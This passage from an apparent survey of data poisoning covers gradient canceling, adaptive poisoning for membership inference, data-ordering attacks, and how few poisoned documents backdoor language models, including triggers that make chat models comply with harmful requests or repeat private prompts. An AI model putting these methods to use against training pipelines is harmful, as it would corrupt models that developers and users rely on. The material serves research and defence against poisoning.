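Retraining for every new point is also slow. Adding two copies per round roughly halved the running time on the digits and lowered the success rate by at most 0.7 percent. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) argue in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that building poisoned points one by one quickly becomes infeasible for deep models and large datasets. They instead train a second network that turns genuine images into poisoned ones, tens of thousands at a time. They alternate between updating this network and a simulated victim, continuing each from its previous state.

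### Cancelling the genuine gradient

An attacker with a target state can avoid retraining altogether by asking what would keep a model there. Gradient descent stops moving where the total gradient is zero. At a harmful state, the genuine data normally have a gradient that pulls the model away, so the poisoned points must supply an equal and opposite one. This is the idea behind Gradient Canceling, by Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. Let r be the number of poisoned points divided by the number of genuine ones, and let g_D and g_P be the average gradients of the two groups at θ′. The attacker needs

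g_D + r · g_P = 0

The poisoning rate is r/(1 + r), so half of the training set is poisoned when r = 1. The attacker starts with a random sample of genuine images, keeps their labels, and alters the pixels to minimise ½|g_D + r·g_P|². The attacker optimises all the points together and keeps θ′ fixed.

*Witches' Brew* matched only the direction of a gradient. Here the length matters too, because poisoned gradients that are too short would not hold the model in place. At r = 0.03, the average poisoned gradient has to be 33 times as long as the average genuine one. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) also starts by choosing a harmful target state, but for a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to actions. It matches only the direction, because its poisoned data have to move an existing model towards the target during fine-tuning, not hold it there.

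Whether the gradients can cancel at all depends on r. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, let t be the *margin* of a point: its score under θ′, counted as positive if the classification agrees with the label. The inner product of θ′ with the point's gradient is then

−t / (1 + eᵗ)

This can never be lower than about −0.28, a value it reaches at t ≈ 1.28. Points with a larger margin fit the model so well that their gradient fades, and points with a negative margin push the other way. Taking the inner product of θ′ with both sides of the cancellation condition gives θ′·g_D + r·(θ′·g_P) = 0, and therefore

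r ≥ τ, where τ = (θ′ · g_D) / 0.28

If θ′·g_D is negative, τ is zero. If the product is positive, training on the genuine data would shrink the weights and make the model less confident. The poisoned points have to push the weights outwards, and each can do so only to a limited extent, however extreme its input. No poisoned set can make θ′ a resting point below τ, but above τ a suitable set exists if the attacker may use any input.

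Lu and colleagues illustrate this with three genuine points, two positive and one negative, for which the best model predicts "positive" everywhere with probability 2/3. Doubling its weights raises that probability to 4/5 without changing any prediction. For this target, τ is about 0.67, so the attacker needs two poisoned points for the three genuine ones. Two copies of the negative example's input, labelled positive, are enough, because four of the five labels are then positive. If the target instead has half the original weights, τ is zero. The threshold therefore depends on the target model's confidence as well as its predictions.

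Least-squares regression has no such threshold, because a single point can have an arbitrarily large gradient in either direction. In the averaging example, one poisoned value of 11 would be enough if the feasible set allowed it, but the limit of 2 raised the minimum to ten points.

Lu and colleagues tested the attack by retraining models on the mixed data. They made most of their target states by directly changing a trained model's weights, within a set limit, to lower its accuracy. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points.

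| Model and dataset | Target state | τ | r = 0.03 | r = 0.1 | r = 1 | r = τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.87 | 1.15 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.78 | 0.98 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 1.29 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 |

At r = 0.03, the gradient-alignment method from *Witches' Brew*, adapted to this goal, lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by only 6.01 points. Gradient Canceling did much of its damage with amounts of poison far below the threshold τ. Poison can move a model toward a target even when there is too little of it to reach that target, so a developer cannot use τ to judge how much poison is harmless.

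The values of τ in the table use the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues report because it predicted their results better. With more than two classes, the proof gives only a necessary condition, and for ten classes its threshold is about four times lower than the table's. Exceeding the threshold does not guarantee success for neural networks either.

The MNIST figures come from poisoned images whose pixel values could leave the normal range. When Lu and colleagues clipped them to that range, the accuracy loss at r = 0.1 fell from 63.83 to 26.77 points for logistic regression and from 20.10 to 12.50 for the convolutional network. Less confident targets made the attack stronger. Halving the weights of the logistic regression target lowered τ from 1.15 to 0.54 and nearly doubled the accuracy loss at r = 0.03, from 22.97 to 44.11 points.

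Xu and colleagues use target states to estimate how hard a single test picture is to attack. They look for parameters that misclassify the picture, but they don't try to bring a victim model to those parameters.

### Why the victim may never reach the resting point

With a convex loss, a state where the gradient vanishes is a minimum, and full training leads there. In a deep network, such a state may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Consider a network with two weights that outputs w₁·w₂·x, trained on one example with x = 1 and label 1. The gradient is zero at (0, 0), but training from almost any other start leads to a state where w₁·w₂ = 1. Even a stable state can be unreachable from a given start. Both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) fit the example perfectly, but a learner that starts at (½, ½) goes to (1, 1), even if the attacker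 wanted (−1, −1).

Gradient Canceling checks only that the gradient is zero. Lu and colleagues note that their definition could include requirements on curvature or stability. An attacker could then exclude saddles and maxima, but would still not know which minimum the victim will reach when training from scratch.

Small batches add another difficulty because the gradients cancel over the whole dataset, not within each batch. At r = 0.03, about one in twenty random batches of 100 contains no poisoned point, and a step on such a batch pushes the model away from θ′. Other batches contain too many poisoned points and push the model too far the other way. A low learning rate keeps these movements small.

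The experiments show that the damage can survive training from scratch. But Lu and colleagues measured accuracy, not distance from θ′, and a similar loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the victim reached the target state. They also used the same random seed for all attacks, so the experiments provide little evidence of how results vary with the starting point.

### How many copies to insert

Adding copies of a poisoned point increases its influence on training, but the best number of copies may be small. *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes a privacy attack that shows this especially clearly. The attacker wants to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, and can see only the labels the model predicts. Before training, the attacker adds copies of the record's input with a wrong label. Ideally, the model then predicts the right label if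 it also trained on the genuine record, and the wrong label if it didn't.

With too few mislabelled copies of a record, both models usually answer correctly, and with too many, both answer incorrectly, so the attacker learns nothing in either case. An earlier attack inserted eight copies per record and worked well when the attacker could see the model's confidence. But when Chaudhari and colleagues combined this kind of poisoning with an existing attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, the combination identified none of the training records at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

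Their own method chooses the number of copies separately for each record. To handle many records at once, the attacker draws 16 random halves of a dataset, so that each record is missing from about half of them. The attacker then repeats these steps:

1. Train one surrogate model on each half, together with all the copies inserted so far.
2. For each record, take the surrogates whose half did not contain it and average their confidence in the correct label.
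3. If the average is above 0.15, add another copy of that record. Otherwise leave its number of copies as it is.

The halves contain different combinations of records, so the test accounts for how the records and their copies affect one another. The number of surrogates the attacker trains does not depend on the number of records. With at most six copies of each record, it is at most 112.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested 500 records on 64 newly trained models. On CIFAR-10, the method inserted an average of 1.4 copies per record. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it identified 22.9 percent of the records that were in the training data, compared with 8.1 percent for the best fixed number of copies. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it needed only 0.6 copies per record.

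The attacker here fits only a whole number to the surrogates, not thousands of pixels, which leaves much less room for state overfitting. Averaging over more models still helped. The attack identified 13.1 percent of the records with one surrogate per record that was not trained on that record, 22.9 percent with eight, and 24.1 percent with 64. The adaptive method beat fixed copying only at low false-alarm rates. On a measure that covers all false-alarm rates, it only matched a single copy per record.

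## How order, timing and dilution change the effect of poisoned data

Suppose 1 percent of the images in a training set are poisoned (500 of 50,000), and the learner shuffles the set into batches of 128. A batch then contains 1.28 poisoned images on average, but about 28 percent of batches (0.99¹²⁸) contain none, so the model trains only on genuine data at those steps.

Two particular poisoned images share a batch far less often, in about 0.25 percent of epochs, because only 127 of the other 49,999 places are in the same batch as the first image. Over 40 epochs, they have about a one in ten chance of sharing a batch at least once. Three particular images share a batch about once in 156,000 epochs. Ten images appear in a particular planned order about once in 3.6 million epochs, and two images at random places in an epoch are on average 130 of its roughly 390 batches apart.

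Each poisoned image shares its batch with an average of 1.27 of the other 499 poisoned images, but which ones changes every epoch. This hardly matters if all the poisoned images push the model the same way, because they are interchangeable. An attack that needs a particular combination or sequence, such as the accumulative attack, almost never gets it.

### Order matters even when all the data are genuine

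Let g_a and g_b be the average gradients of two batches at the state θ, and let H_a and H_b be the Hessians of their losses. A model that trains on a and then on b ends up at roughly

θ − η(g_a + g_b) + η² · H_b g_a

In the other order, the last term is η² · H_a g_b. The two gradients have the same sum either way, so order matters only because the first step changes the gradient of the second batch. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, wrote out this expansion for a whole epoch. It has one such term for every pair of batches, or about 76,000 for 390 batches. Each term is small at a low learning rate, but someone who controls the order can try to choose one in which the terms accumulate.

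The two-weight example from earlier gives an idea of how much order matters. The model starts at weights (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1 and trains once on the poisoned point (2, 2) and once on the genuine example (0, 1), both labelled 1. The target output rises to 0.2 if the poisoned point comes first, but only to 0.16 if the genuine example does.

Shumailov and colleagues attacked image and text classifiers without altering any data. Their attacker controls the part of the training system that delivers examples to the model, such as the storage software. During the first epoch, the attacker doesn't interfere, but trains a surrogate model on the same batches. It then ranks the examples by the surrogate's loss and delivers them in a harmful order, for instance from lowest loss to highest. The attacker can *reorder* whole batches, *reshuffle* single examples between batches, or *replace*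 examples, so that some appear repeatedly and others not at all.

The table gives the best test accuracy that the victim reached, in percent. The ranges cover four different orderings.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Reordering batches | 78.2 to 79.7 | 51.5 to 54.0 | 90.4 to 91.8 |
| Reshuffling examples | 26.1 to 31.0 | 18.0 to 31.4 | 56.5 to 89.2 |

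The last row can mislead because its best results came from the first epoch, before the attacker had changed anything. In almost all later epochs, the image classifiers did no better than guessing. Reshuffling does much more harm than reordering because it produces batches of only easy or only hard examples, whose gradients no longer resemble the gradient of the whole dataset. Reordering leaves each batch a random sample, and it didn't harm the text classifier at all. The CIFAR-10 runs used Adam with a learning rate of 0.1, which is very high for that method. Shumailov and colleagues found that the attacks need a sufficiently high learning rate, which is consistent with the η² in the formula.

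An attacker who chooses training images with replacement could even plant a backdoor using only genuine images. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of a batch of images with the trigger and the wrong label, then searches the dataset for genuine images whose gradient is close to it. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 91 percent of the time (±13 points) when the attacker could see the model and 68 percent (±19 points) when the attacker had only a surrogate. With ordinary poisoned images, it worked 99 percent of the time. This state-adaptive attacker has no poisoned points and relies entirely on choosing what the model trains on at each state, so the attack fails if the learner shuffles the data itself and can trust the shuffle.

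Li and colleagues, who made the inverted images discussed earlier, also tested a much smaller intervention. They chose only the first few training examples, from a pool of 5,000, and the rest followed as usual. For each position, they tried every unused candidate and picked the one that gave the lowest sum of weights in a chosen layer, again hoping to produce dead ReLU units. Ordering 100 of the 60,000 MNIST examples this way lowered accuracy after five epochs from 95.93 to 95.04 percent.

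A difference of 0.89 points from one run per condition is weak evidence. The effect also didn't grow steadily with the number of ordered examples, since 20 of them lowered accuracy by 0.54 points and 50 lowered it by only 0.26. Several runs with a random opening sequence would show how much accuracy varies between shuffles. The attacker also needs to know the victim's starting weights.

### Diluting a fixed number of poisoned documents

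An attacker who only publishes text can't control the training order, but needs to know how much poison will still have an effect after it is mixed with other data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained language models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters and placed poisoned documents at random positions in the data. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). A given poisoning rate therefore always meant the same amount of poison, so the experiment couldn't show whether the rate or the amount mattered.

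*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, from October 2025, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for matching data to model size. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran each configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

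Each poisoned document consisted of the beginning of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured the effect by the rise in *perplexity*, which is higher for text to which a language model assigns a lower probability. A rise of more than 50 corresponds to visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size ended with a rise of more than 200.

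Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. This 22-fold dilution made little difference. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents. This pattern was most consistent in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

The word "near-constant" leaves some room, because the researchers tried only three numbers. If every size needs somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, the requirement could still grow by a factor of up to 2.5 over the range they tested. Their fine-tuning experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, give a finer picture. There the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For β poisoned examples in a dataset of n, the researchers fitted the success rate with the formula

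success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

According to this formula, an 80 percent success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas might fit just as well.

These experiments, like the other language and DNA experiments in this section, used poisons that were fixed in advance and not tuned to any model state. They therefore test the effect of mixing, but not whether a poison overfits to a particular model state.

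Uncrafted poison can, however, work at very different points in a model's training. The researchers took three saved states of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches. They trained each on batches of pure poison at the same low learning rate. In all three cases the backdoor was strong after four batches, regardless of how much clean text the model had seen.

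### Many poisoned points in one batch, or one in many

Two datasets with the same number of poisoned samples can differ in how those samples are spread across batches. To study this, the researchers resumed Pythia's training from its halfway point, with batches of 1,024 text samples. The poison taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (10, 25 or 50 percent) and how often poisoned batches appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

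The frequency of poisoned batches had almost no effect on the number of poisoned samples needed to implant the backdoor. Clean steps between poisoned batches delayed the backdoor but did little to weaken it. Batches with a higher density of poison required more poisoned samples in total.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* hypothesizes that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. At a density of 10 percent, about 1,000 poisoned samples are spread over ten batches, which gives ten steps. At 50 percent, the same samples give only two. The results fit this hypothesis well, since training with denser batches took only slightly fewer poisoned steps, even though each batch held up to five times as much poison.

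Averaging the gradients in a batch doesn't by itself predict this, because for very small steps, ten similar poisoned points in one batch should move the model as far as ten batches with one each. But all the gradients in a batch are computed at the same model state. When the points arrive in separate batches, the model has already responded to the earlier ones, so each new gradient corrects the remaining error. Adam's rescaling probably adds to the effect, because a batch with five times as much poison doesn't produce a step five times as long. The researchers leave the explanation to future work, and a test with plain gradient descent would help separate these two causes.

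The distinction between poisoned documents and poisoned steps seldom matters for a one-shot attacker, because a few hundred documents among billions almost always land in separate batches. At higher poisoning rates, more poisoned examples share a batch, so there are fewer poisoned steps than poisoned examples. In the example at the start of this section, 500 poisoned images produce only about 280 poisoned steps per epoch.

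### Early, late or spread out

In their fine-tuning experiments with Llama, the researchers also moved all the poisoned data to the beginning or end of the run. They trained for one epoch on 1,000 or 10,000 examples and compared each setting's median over five runs. The results depended on whether the learning rate stayed constant or fell steadily.

| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
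|---|---|---|
| Spread at random | Worked best | Worked about as well |
| All at the end | Worked with about 100 examples or more | Mostly failed |
| All at the beginning | Mostly failed | Mostly failed |

Poison at the beginning of training fails because the clean examples that follow weaken the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success rate was close to zero regardless of how much poison was used. Poison at the end avoids this, but if the learning rate decreases during training, the poison has very little effect on each update. With a rate that falls linearly to zero, examples in the last 2 percent of the run get on average 1 percent of the starting rate, compared with half for examples spread over the whole run. The same trade-off applied to Wang and Chaudhuri's order-aware attacks.

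One result doesn't fit this explanation. With a constant learning rate, 20 poisoned examples left a working backdoor when they came first but not when they came last, even though no later training could have erased it. The clean fine-tuning must have made the backdoor harder to learn. In line with this, poison at the end needed fewer examples after 1,000 clean examples than after 10,000. The researchers call this path dependence and have no good explanation for it. It is the clearest sign in their experiments that the effect of uncrafted poison, too, depends on the model's state. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the poison's position, because they also moved an equal number of examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests without the trigger.

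An attacker or an experimenter with control over timing could also raise the dose gradually. Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, built such schedules for models that learn from DNA sequences and continue them letter by letter or block by block. Their backdoor makes a model write a fixed, biologically meaningless sequence after a short trigger motif. For N poisoned samples in a run of T positions, the even schedule spaces the samples equally. The escalating schedule puts sample i, counting from zero, at position

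(T − 1) · √((i + 1)/N)

The model has then seen N·f² poisoned samples after a fraction f of the run. A quarter of them arrive in the first half of training and 19 percent in the last tenth.

Koilakos and colleagues used escalating schedules in their main runs and tested the model at regular intervals. They found no sign of the backdoor while less than about 0.35 percent of the samples seen so far were poisoned. With the motif that was easiest to learn, the smaller of their two models (100 million parameters) produced the fixed sequence in 14 percent of tests when the poisoned share was 0.42 percent, in more than 80 percent of tests by about 0.6 percent, and in all tests at 0.69 percent. The hardest motif needed a poisoned share of up to 1 percent to work reliably.

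These thresholds are specific to the schedule. Under the formula above, the current share of poison is always twice the share so far, so a model whose training data has been 0.6 percent poison so far is now receiving 1.2 percent. The amount of poison, the current rate and the amount of training all rise together, so a single run can't separate their effects. Koilakos and colleagues describe their thresholds as lower bounds, since little clean data follows the late poison and a schedule that spreads the poison evenly might need more of it.

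This is plausible but uncertain, because they report no direct comparison with even spacing. Their learning rate also fell during training, to a tenth of its peak in the smaller model, which should weaken late poison. In the Llama experiments, this effect made poison at the end mostly useless. An escalating schedule is less extreme than placing the poison at the end, and only a run with the same number of evenly spaced samples would show which effect is larger.

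### What later training removes

Training on clean data after the poison can weaken a backdoor, at a speed that depends on what the data contain. When the researchers trained a poisoned Pythia on ordinary text for at least another 1,700 steps, the German backdoor faded slowly. In one run, only five of 143,000 batches contained poison, and the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. Each doubling of clean training therefore lowers the success rate by about the same amount, so the first hundred steps lower it far more than the hundred steps after the thousandth.

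The density and frequency of the poisoned data also influenced how long the backdoor lasted. Three mixtures that varied in both all produced success rates of almost 100 percent, which then declined at different speeds. One rate fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. A success rate measured right after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how long the backdoor will last. Three curves are too few to establish a rule for how density and frequency affect the decline, and the researchers don't propose one.

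Clean training can help the attacker by making early poison harder to notice. Right after poisoning, some models also switched to German after strings that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly stopped these responses to similar strings, but the backdoor remained.

Developers of chat models follow pretraining with more focused training, and Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 whether poison survives it. They first trained their models on good answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers, to make them helpful and safe. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, three of four attacks still had a measurable effect:

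- After a trigger, models produced gibberish, in some cases for every prompt.
- After a different trigger, models repeated the text of their prompt, which could expose private instructions. This worked better on larger models.
- Without any trigger, models leaned towards a chosen product or a false fact.

The gibberish attack persisted even when poisoned data made up 0.001 percent of the 100 billion tokens, or about a million tokens. The fourth attack, meant to make models answer harmful requests, did not measurably persist.

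A likely reason for the difference is that safety training contains many refusals of harmful requests, which contradict the fourth attack, but nothing about gibberish after a rare string. The 2025 experiments with the German backdoor are consistent with this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, which directly contradict the planted behaviour but don't contain the trigger. In one commercial chat model, 100 such examples lowered the success rate to below 30 percent, and in Pythia, 2,000 brought it close to zero. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* therefore doesn't claim that its backdoors would survive a developer's full training process.

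A failed trigger in the DNA experiments shows how genuine data can compete with poison during training as well. The larger model, with 800 million parameters, reads DNA in blocks of six letters. One trigger, based on a common genetic motif, consisted of two blocks, the second being ATATAT. The pair was rare in the genuine data, but ATATAT alone was the third most frequent block, with about 31 million occurrences. Roughly 27,000 poisoned samples trained the model to predict one continuation after ATATAT, while the genuine occurrences trained it to predict others. The backdoor never worked, even when 2 percent of the samples were poisoned.

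Koilakos and colleagues express this competition as a ratio:

ρ = (poisoned samples) / (genuine occurrences of the trigger's last block)

For the failed trigger, ρ was 0.0009. For the two triggers that worked in the same model, it was 0.0045 and 0.0039. To check that the last block mattered most, the researchers replaced each block of the failed trigger in turn and measured how much the clean model's prediction changed. The last block had 2.8 times as much influence as the one before it. A nearly identical trigger worked in the smaller model, which reads single letters. One failure among three triggers is too little data to establish a critical value of ρ, but the mechanism does explain the 250-document result. Text that never contains the trigger barely competes with the poison, so adding more of it lowers the poison's share of the data but does little to weaken its effect.

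### A theory of dilution

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studies how general performance on clean text falls as the poisoning rate ε rises. It covers overall damage, as in an availability attack, not backdoors.

In a smooth model with a single well-defined optimum, the damage grows with ε², so halving the poisoning rate cuts the damage to a quarter. The learner in the earlier example, which estimates an average, shows why. If the genuine examples are all 0 and a share ε of the data has the value 2, the estimate is 2ε. Its loss on genuine data is half the squared error, or 2ε². In general, a little poison shifts the parameters in proportion to ε, but the loss on genuine data is flat at its minimum, so the shift raises that loss only in proportion to ε².

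Halder and colleagues' own language models didn't follow this rule. The increase in perplexity was close to C·εᵃ, where the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. They prove that smooth dependence on ε can't generically produce such an exponent at the optimum, and they trace it to *heavy tails*, meaning that rare examples carry much of the useful information.

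They work this out exactly for a linear model with P weights and D training examples, in which each example provides information about one weight. The learner caps the influence of any single example at a level τ. A low cap discards useful information from rare genuine examples, and a high cap lets poisoned ones do more harm. How the harm depends on ε depends on how many genuine examples each weight has:

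- If D is only a few times P, or smaller, each weight has few genuine examples, and a single poisoned one can shift it by an amount proportional to τ. Only a share of the weights proportional to ε is affected, so the damage grows as ε·τ².
- If D is very much larger than P, each weight has many genuine and many poisoned examples. Averaging reduces the shift to about ε·τ, and the damage grows as (ε·τ)².

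The learner can then choose the best cap for each poisoning rate ε. The chance that an example is larger than t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means a heavier tail. The remaining damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)) when there are few examples per weight, and as ε^(2−2/q) when there are many. At q = 2, the exponents are ½ and 1, so cutting the poisoning rate to a hundredth reduces the damage to a tenth with few examples per weight and to a hundredth with many. Simulations by Halder and colleagues agree with both exponents and show a gradual change between them.

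The model helps explain why the same poisoning rate can be harmless in one place and harmful in another. A weight with few genuine examples resembles a rare trigger, where there is too little clean data to outweigh the poison, though this comparison goes beyond the paper. The exact results can't show how training order matters, because the learner computes its weights from sums over the whole dataset.

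Training time appears only in the link that Halder and colleagues propose to language models. They suggest that stopping after a time T acts like the cap, because the model learns some directions in parameter space much more slowly than others. If the error left over from clean learning shrinks as T^(−β) and the influence of poison grows as T^γ, balancing the two gives an exponent of a = 2β/(β + γ). They assume that clean learning is faster than the build-up of poison, which puts a between 1 and 2. They found signs of the required heavy tail in a 168-million-parameter model. But they present the link as a hypothesis, and the argument also assumes that training stops near the point of balance, which depends on ε.

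## What robustness costs in attack strength

A poisoned point that has to work at many model states is usually weaker at some of them than a point made for that state alone. Write s(z, θ) for the attack strength of a poisoned point z at the state θ. If the attacker knows θ, the best available result is

M(θ) = max s(z, θ) over all z in the feasible set F

Let z̄ be the point in F with the highest average strength over the states the victim might be in. Since z̄ is one of the candidates in that maximum, it can never beat the best point at a known state:

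s(z̄, θ) ≤ M(θ) for every θ

Averaging both sides over the possible states gives the cost of not knowing the state:

cost = E[M(θ)] − E[s(z̄, θ)] ≥ 0

Robustness doesn't weaken the attack when the same point is best at every state the victim might be in, but it weakens the attack a lot when points that help the attacker at one state hurt at another. Suppose the victim is equally likely to be in either of two states, and every point that helps the attacker at one does equal harm at the other. Then the best average strength is zero, however much the attacker could achieve by knowing the state.

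### The cost in the two-weight example

In units of the learning rate, the point (a, a) raises the target output by a at weights (0, 0) and by a(1 − a) at weights (0, 1). An attacker who knew the weights would choose a = 2 in the first case, gaining 2, and a = ½ in the second, gaining ¼, for an average gain of 1.125. An attacker who didn't know them would do best with a = 1, which gains 0.5 on average. Not knowing the weights therefore reduces the average gain by 0.625, which is more than half.

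Partial knowledge of the model's state changes the best choice. If the model is at (0, 0) with probability p, the best average choice is a = 1/(2(1 − p)), up to the limit of 2, which it reaches at p = ¾. An attacker who is at least 75 percent sure of the state therefore does best on average by using the point made for that state, despite the risk of a reversal.

Mixing several kinds of poisoned point doesn't avoid the loss of attack strength. If half the points have a = 2 and half have a = ½, the average effect per point is 1.25 at (0, 0) and −0.875 at (0, 1), which is worse overall than using a = 1 throughout. When the steps are small enough that the effects add up, no mixture can have a better average than the best single point.

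The feasible set determines how large the cost is. The table varies it and treats both states as equally likely.

| Permitted inputs, all with label 1 | Average strength if the state is known | Best average for one fixed point | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, a) with a up to ½ | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| (a, a) with a up to 2 | 1.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Any (x₁, x₂) with both values between 0 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

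In the last row, robustness doesn't reduce attack strength because the attacker can use (2, 0), which acts on w₁ alone and is best at both states. Robustness doesn't reduce attack strength in the first row either, but only because the strongest permitted point is too weak to reverse, so a small reduction doesn't mean the attack is strong.

An attacker who could change images without limit could use a copy of the target with the attacker's label, which would work at every model state. *Witches' Brew* notes that, with one poisoned image and one target, crafting without this limit becomes the problem, known from privacy research, of recovering an image from the direction of its gradient. The copy may not be the strongest poison, since another permitted image might have a longer gradient, but the attacker never has to compromise on the copy's gradient direction to suit different states.

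Attack success also falls when one poisoned set has to serve several target images. *Witches' Brew* measured this on CIFAR-10 with randomly drawn targets. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, the success rate per target was 90 percent for one target, 65 percent for two and 36 percent for four. Part of the drop comes from having fewer poisoned images per target. But when the rate rose with the number of targets, so that each still had 1 percent, success was 65 percent for four targets, 44 percent for five and 31 percent for six. The targets seem to have interfered with each other as well as sharing the poison. The attack still caused more errors in total, with 16 targets at a 4 percent rate giving about three misclassified images per model on average.

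### Narrower feasible sets

Any restriction on the permitted inputs can also lower M(θ), because at a given state the best point in a feasible set cannot be stronger than the best point in a larger set that contains it. Experiments are needed to determine the size of the loss and the final result of many such steps.

For very small inputs, an experimenter can find the most harmful point by trying them all. Bouaziz and colleagues did this with a network that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs whether exactly one of them exceeds ½. After training the network, they tried each point on a grid with the wrong label, adding enough copies to make up a chosen share of the data, and took one step of gradient descent. With the most harmful point at a share of 10 percent, that single step brought accuracy close to guessing, but at 0.5 percent one step was not enough.

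For CIFAR-10 they compared three feasible sets, each contained in the one before:

- any real numbers as pixel values;
- valid images, with whole pixel values from 0 to 255;
- valid images close to a real image in the attacker's own collection.

The state-adaptive version of Little Is Enough, used against plain gradient descent, became less effective with each restriction. Keeping the version of the model with the best validation accuracy, instead of the last one, limited the damage.

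The strictness of the third set is harder to judge. The printed definition limits the sum of all pixel changes to 32/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is 32 brightness steps shared among 3,072 numbers, so the attacker can hardly change the picture. The attacker can still choose any label, so the attack would rely mainly on putting wrong labels on real images. If Bouaziz and colleagues meant 32 steps for each number, the usual kind of limit in this literature, the set would be looser than the one in most of the *Witches' Brew* experiments.

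### Changing only the labels

An attacker who can't alter inputs has a much smaller feasible set. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies a state-adaptive attacker of this kind. The attacker sees the model and everyone's data, but cannot add or remove examples or edit their inputs. In every round, the attacker controls a fraction k of the examples and can change the labels of at most a fraction b of those, so the share of wrong labels in the batch is at most k·b.

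In logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, the gradient of an example with input x and label y is (σ − y)·x, where σ is the probability the model assigns to label 1. Changing the label from 1 to 0 adds x to the gradient, and changing it from 0 to 1 subtracts x. If the honest data would move the parameters in direction d, the first change opposes that movement by d·x and the second by −d·x. The attacker computes how much changing each controlled example's label would oppose the movement, then changes the labels with the largest positive values until the budget runs out. With several classes, the attacker first finds the most harmful label for each example and then ranks the examples in the same way.

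El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this choice is optimal for one round when the learner averages the gradients. In an early version of their paper, they claimed the same for a rule that picked the examples with the lowest d·x and set their labels to 1 where that value was negative. This rule can waste the budget on examples that already have label 1 and pass over an example with label 1 and a large positive d·x. They later corrected this by ranking examples by gain.

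The formula also shows that, for a linear classifier, flipping a label changes the gradient by x or −x whatever the parameters are, so only a change in d can make an effective flip ineffective. This argument doesn't hold for a deep network, because its features also change during training.

In the early experiments, which used two classes and logistic regression, the attacker kept the model no better than guessing while controlling less than 25 percent of the data in each epoch. The later experiments used all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 200 epochs of training and six runs per setting. At equal k·b, optimised flips generally lowered accuracy more than random ones for both logistic regression and a two-layer network, so the damage came partly from the choice of labels.

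For a fixed number of flips, the attacker did better by controlling many examples and changing few of them than by controlling few and changing most. With k = 50 percent and b = 10 percent, for example, the attacker can change 5 percent of the batch and choose those labels from half of it. With k = 5 percent and b = 100 percent, the attacker can change the same number of labels but can't choose which ones. Here too, a larger feasible set gives a stronger best option at the current state.

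El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also compared label flipping with attackers who send gradients directly. The learner combined the gradients of 100 participants by taking the median of each coordinate, or by discarding the highest and lowest 10 percent before averaging. In both cases, optimised label flips did nearly as much damage as the gradient attack Little Is Enough. But that attack used a fixed shift of three standard deviations, whereas Bouaziz and colleagues searched for the most harmful shift. A better-tuned gradient attack might have outperformed label flipping by more.

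None of these experiments measures how much strength an attack loses when the attacker can poison the data only once. The attacker recomputes the labels every round, so an example can have a wrong label in one round and the right one in the next. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that an attacker who cannot see the model could run a surrogate alongside it, but they expect this to be less effective. The obvious test of a one-shot attack would be to record the label flips from one run, keep those labels unchanged, and train a new model on them in random order.

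### What the extra computation buys

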